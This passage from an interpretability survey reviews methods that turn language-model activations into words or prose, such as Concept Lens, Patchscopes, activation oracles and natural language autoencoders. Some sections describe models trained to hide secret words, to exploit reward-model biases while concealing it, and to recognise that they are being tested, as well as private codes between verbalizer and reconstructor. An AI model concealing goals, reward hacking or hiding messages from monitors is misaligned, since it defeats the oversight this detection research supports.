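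This test shows that the vectors preserve a word's identity, but not that they preserve how separate words combine in a new phrase. The model may have just joined the word's fragments through detokenization, as it does with familiar words.

### Finding the right candidate

The main test used 2,400 prompts. Each described a concept without giving its name, which was two to four tokens long, and asked for one of the concept's properties. In a similar example from the paper, the model has to identify a black hole from a description of its gravity and then name its boundary, the event horizon.

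The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each step succeeded. A concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any layer in a broad middle band. "Supplied" means the researchers themselves added the right concept to the candidates.

| Model | Right concept proposed | Found by Concept Lens | Found when supplied | Found by template lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 91.9 | 19.9 |
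| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 90.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 98.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 80.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 83.3 | 23.5 |

Most failures came from the first stage. When the right concept was among the candidates, the scoring usually ranked it highly, but in four of the five models the method proposed it less than half the time. The template lens had a similar problem, because its list of 38,400 concepts included only 25.7% of the right ones.

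Concept Lens worked better when its starting list came from the R-lens, a version of the J-lens that traces effects back through the layers by different rules and gives clearer readouts in early layers. The average success rate across the five models rose from 36.6% to 54.5%.

The candidates come partly from the prompt, not only from the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time. When the model proposed concepts from the prompt alone, with no first token from the lens, the R-lens version still found the right one on 41–55% of prompts. In Qwen3.6-27B, it did better without the first token, at 52.8% against 40.3%. Proposing a concept is therefore no evidence that the activation represents it, so that evidence has to come from the score.

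The researchers tested the score by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing the activation with one from a paired prompt about a different concept. The original concept then ranked among the top ten candidates in 1–11% of cases, down from 61–88%, so the ranking depends on the activation.

The comparison is less favourable to Concept Lens when the baseline ranks the candidates by how likely the model is to write them after the prompt, without using any intermediate activation. When the right concept was a candidate, this baseline put it in the top ten 71–88% of the time, compared with 85–98% for Concept Lens with the R-lens. In the three largest models, the difference was less than four percentage points, even though Concept Lens could use its best result from many layers. A good guess from the text would therefore have been enough for much of this benchmark.

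Swapping concepts gives better evidence that the vectors affect the model's output. The researchers removed one concept's vector and added the vector of a paired concept that changes the answer to the same question. With J-lens vectors, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one dropped out in 16–59% of trials. Random vectors did this in under 2% of trials. Template vectors did so in only 1–10%, much less often than their results in Claude would suggest, perhaps because the models, prompts and exact procedure differed.

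The wording of the prompt can also change the result. On a subset of the questions, the researchers rephrased the prompts and asked for only the answer. Concept Lens with the J-lens then found the right concept at most 4.2% of the time in Qwen3-14B, but still found it 43–56% of the time in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept with these prompts. If so, the low figure would accurately reflect what the model represented, but there is no independent record to check this against.

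### From a list to a claim

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats an activation as an unordered collection of concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how they are related. "A spider has eight legs", "A spider does not have eight legs" and "Eight spiders have legs" would all give the same readout if those three words ranked highest each time. The researchers think the model may well give its concepts roles or combine them into relations that the lens cannot detect. For example, the lens cannot detect binding IDs because the vocabulary has no name for them.

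Decoded phrases remove part of this limitation. "Black hole" is a single entry with its words in order, and "blackmail him by revealing" specifies an action, a target and a method. But these relations could come from the language model that writes the phrases rather than from the activation. If an activation contained only "expose", "affair" and "executive" as separate concepts, the model would probably still write "expose his affair", because few other arrangements make sense.

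The oracle lens also adds up the vectors for its phrases, so it loses any relation between phrases. It could show that Greg is the nurse only if a single phrase contained both his name and his job.

One Concept Lens result comes close to a judgement about claims. Concept Lens tested Llama-3.1-8B on two similar puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the top candidate phrase was "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. This suggests that the activation reflected the conflict even though the answer did not. However, the phrase doesn't identify the conflicting statements or their content.

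The scoring stage accepts any candidate, so a researcher could use it to test for relations directly. They could take the activation at the full stop after "Ann loves Ben", score both "Ann loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ann" against it, and then repeat the comparison with the original sentence reversed. Both candidates contain the same words, so if the right one consistently scored higher, that would be evidence that the activation encodes who loves whom. The researcher should also try the original sentence in the passive, to check that the higher score doesn't just come from matching word order. If the two candidates scored the same, the lens would have recovered only the words, though the relation might still be stored elsewhere or in a form the lens can't decode.

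## Describing activations in free text

Lists of words and short phrases leave out most relations, and propositional probes can't output "not" or "every". A sentence can express all of these, so several groups have used language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. The main risk is confabulation, where the model writes a fluent description that the activation does not support.

### Asking a model about its own activation

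The simplest approach needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed three steps:

1. Run the model on a source text and save one activation, such as the one at the last token of a name.
2. Give the model a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the activation at "X" with the saved one and let the model write its answer.

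SelfIE, a method that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* groups with Patchscopes, also has a language model describe an inserted activation.

When the source text was "Alexander the Great", the last token's activations from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression and finally Alexander. This fits the evidence that models join the parts of a name over several layers. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, Patchscopes clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

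Moving the activation to a new prompt prevents anything else in the source text from affecting the answer. However, the layers after the insertion can add information. If the activation identifies only France, the model can still write that the capital is Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore don't claim that the activation stores everything in the description.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to measure which of two answers dominates a model's reasoning. For example, they told a model that the capital of France was New York and then asked for the capital. They inserted activations from the model's reasoning into the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and counted how often the resulting texts mentioned Paris or New York.

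The score was the rate for the true answer minus the rate for the false one. Its median in Gemma-3 27B was 0.45 with no misleading text, 0.34 when the prompt only mentioned the false answer ("New York is a city"), and −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer. The score therefore depends on what the prompt asserts as well as on the names in it, perhaps partly because the model writes more about New York when the prompt asserts the false answer.

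However, the score depends only on whether a text names the city. A text stating that New York is the capital of France and one denying it would count equally. Averaging over many layers and tokens is meant to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but it does not distinguish between different claims about the city. The method therefore measures the strength of a concept, and the researchers take the rest of the proposition from their own question.

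### When familiar associations win

Claims that contradict common knowledge are a harder test, because the model can't guess them. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They inserted the activations at "broccoli" into a question about whether the object was green or purple, and the models tended to answer "green".

The researchers compared nouns for which a model strongly preferred one colour with nouns for which it had no strong preference. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the strong preferences reduced the rate of faithful answers by 18.84% on average. For the nouns with a preferred colour, Llama3-8B gave the colour stated in the text only 23% of the time.

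Their correction compares the model's scores with and without the inserted activation. If s is the score for a possible next word, the corrected score is

(1 + α) s(inserted) − α s(not inserted)

Suppose "green" scores 5 and "purple" scores 4 when the activation is inserted. When the ordinary word "broccoli" is used instead, "green" still scores 5 but "purple" scores only 1. If α is 1, the corrected scores are 10 − 5 = 5 for "green" and 8 − 1 = 7 for "purple", so the model now gives the right answer, "purple".

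The correction raised Llama3-8B's success rate on colours from 23% to 56%, and Qwen3-4B's from 48% to 73%. This suggests that the activations carried the colour in many of the failed cases. But the right answer was always the less usual colour, so a correction that favoured unusual answers would also have raised the success rate. Repeating the test with green broccoli would show how much of the gain came from the activation.

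### Training a model to read activations

An ordinary model has never had to describe an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives activations together with a question about them. The roughly one million training examples came from three tasks:

- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle answers questions about instructions the model received, such as to talk like a pirate.
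- **Classification.** It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true.
- **Surrounding text.** Given the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens, it writes up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the method adds the saved activation v to the activation h already at the placeholder:

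h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

This rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another task used a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% on this task, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way, so they had learned something fairly general about reading activations.

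Training on surrounding text also teaches oracles a shortcut. An oracle can reconstruct the nearby words from an activation and answer the question from those words, as any reader of the text could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion and say it makes oracles hard to evaluate. They also set out to fix two other faults, invented details and answers too vague to be wrong.

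The researchers made four changes to the recipe. The most effective was a new set of questions. To write them, another language model split a model's written reasoning into two parts and asked a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. They also trained the oracle on text the model itself had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

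Together, the changes raised the oracle's average score on the researchers' tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The oracle invented more details at first, which the researchers attribute to its more specific answers, but its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% with the later changes.

The original oracles could already read several token positions, and Bauer and colleagues show how much this can matter. They asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's activation, and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a single token could work better than the full sequence for the secret words.

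Giving an oracle activations from several positions makes its answers about propositions harder to interpret. If it receives the activations at "Ann", "loves" and "Ben" in order, it can combine them itself. A correct answer would then show that the parts were available, as a probe on averaged activations does, but not that the model had formed the whole claim.

Sampling several answers helps identify unreliable ones. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions but raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. However, this filter can't catch consistent biases, such as an oracle always describing broccoli as green.

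### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two models that check each other. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to reproduce h. If R(z) is its attempt, training minimizes

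loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer R(z) comes to h.

The loss does not require z to be readable or true. The Anthropic researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from the summaries' style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction continued to improve.

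The measure of success was the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. In three Claude models, it was typically 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end. The descriptions also improved on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

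Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models had not developed a hidden code in the choice or order of words.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether this changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed everything related to the rabbit to suit a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. With a strong enough edit, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.

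The second test comes closer to changing a proposition. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but Claude almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit did not add the word "odd", it can't have worked just by making that word more likely.

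However, the vector might carry only a general sense of punishment, not the information that the punishment applies to *even* numbers. That general sense could make Claude more inclined to do as the user asked. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Why a false description can score well

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any specific claim by another method.

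The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although one might expect it to fall because false claims should not help the reconstructor. Deleting a single true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if the description is inaccurate. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the description would score about as well if it claimed instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class. Deleting a false claim related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim,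 as they would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter. If r(z) is the reconstruction score for a description, and z′ is the same description with one claim changed to a false alternative, the claim's grounding is

Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. On a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved the score and hiding their content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend on the general subject. Probes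 also recovered the specific facts poorly, which suggests that most of those facts were missing from the activation.

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. The reconstructor learned to rely on false statements. In an invented example, the verbalizer might write "the boat is blue" whenever the hero wins, and the reconstructor might learn to interpret this as the hero winning. The description would then be false but useful to the reconstructor. Such private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training.

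Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed the codes. In the parts of the stories that the codes affected, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. Paraphrasing might miss such a code, because a good paraphrase of "the boat is blue" still means that the boat is blue. The rewriting tests on Claude therefore do not rule out such a code.

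Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read. New verbalizers then stated those facts almost perfectly in the artificial stories, but only 44–46% of the time in Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. This training also changes the model that researchers want to understand. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead trains the describing model through preference optimization, which generally means learning from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

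### Descriptions as evidence in an audit

False details matter less when a description only has to suggest what to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Its training texts described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this.

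An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With the free-text descriptions, it could find the cause without access to the training data, but it could not do so reliably with sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the model added chocolate to a recipe, and the description linked this to known biases of reward models. The descriptions did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual biases.

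*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout for a model trained to please biased reward models. These words are useful clues too, but a free-text description can connect the chocolate to the bias, which makes it a better starting point for an investigation. However, the verbalizer can add a connection that isn't in the activation, whereas the lens produces its words by a fixed calculation.

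That risk was unusually high in this audit because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. An activation that represented only "chocolate" and "reward" might have been enough to prompt it to describe the study. The agent would still have found the right cause, but the activation would not have contained the claim.

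Descriptions of what Claude believes are even harder to check. In 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts suggested that Claude knew it was being tested. Claude wrote this openly in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might instead represent the prompts' artificial style, which would also decrease as the prompts became more realistic.

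### Testing the structure of a description

"Ann loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ann", the pair that could test Concept Lens, are equally plausible, so they can also show whether a description's structure comes from the activation.

The decoder should receive only the activation from the full stop, not the text. The table lists the answers that three kinds of decoder would give to "Who loves the other?"

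| Sentence | Reads the roles | Reads only the words | Takes the first name as the lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Ben | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Ben loves Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben |
| Ben is loved by Ann | Ann | Ann | Ben |
| Ann is loved by Ben | Ben | Ann | Ann |

The second and third decoders would each be right half the time, so only a decoder that recovers the roles could do well on all four sentences. The test should use many names and verbs, including combinations absent from the decoder's training data.

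Success would show that the activation contains the roles, but the model might not use them. A natural-language autoencoder could test this. The researcher would write "Ann loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ann" as descriptions, use the reconstructor to turn both into activations, and add the difference between them at the full stop. If the model uses the roles stored there, its answer to "Who loves Ben?" should change. Rewriting the description in the passive should leave the answer unchanged. The reconstructor should be trained separately from the verbalizer, so that the result can't depend on a private code between the two.

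The edit might fail even if the decoder succeeds, because the model could answer from the activations at the names, as Qwen3-32B did when it had to name the tall character.
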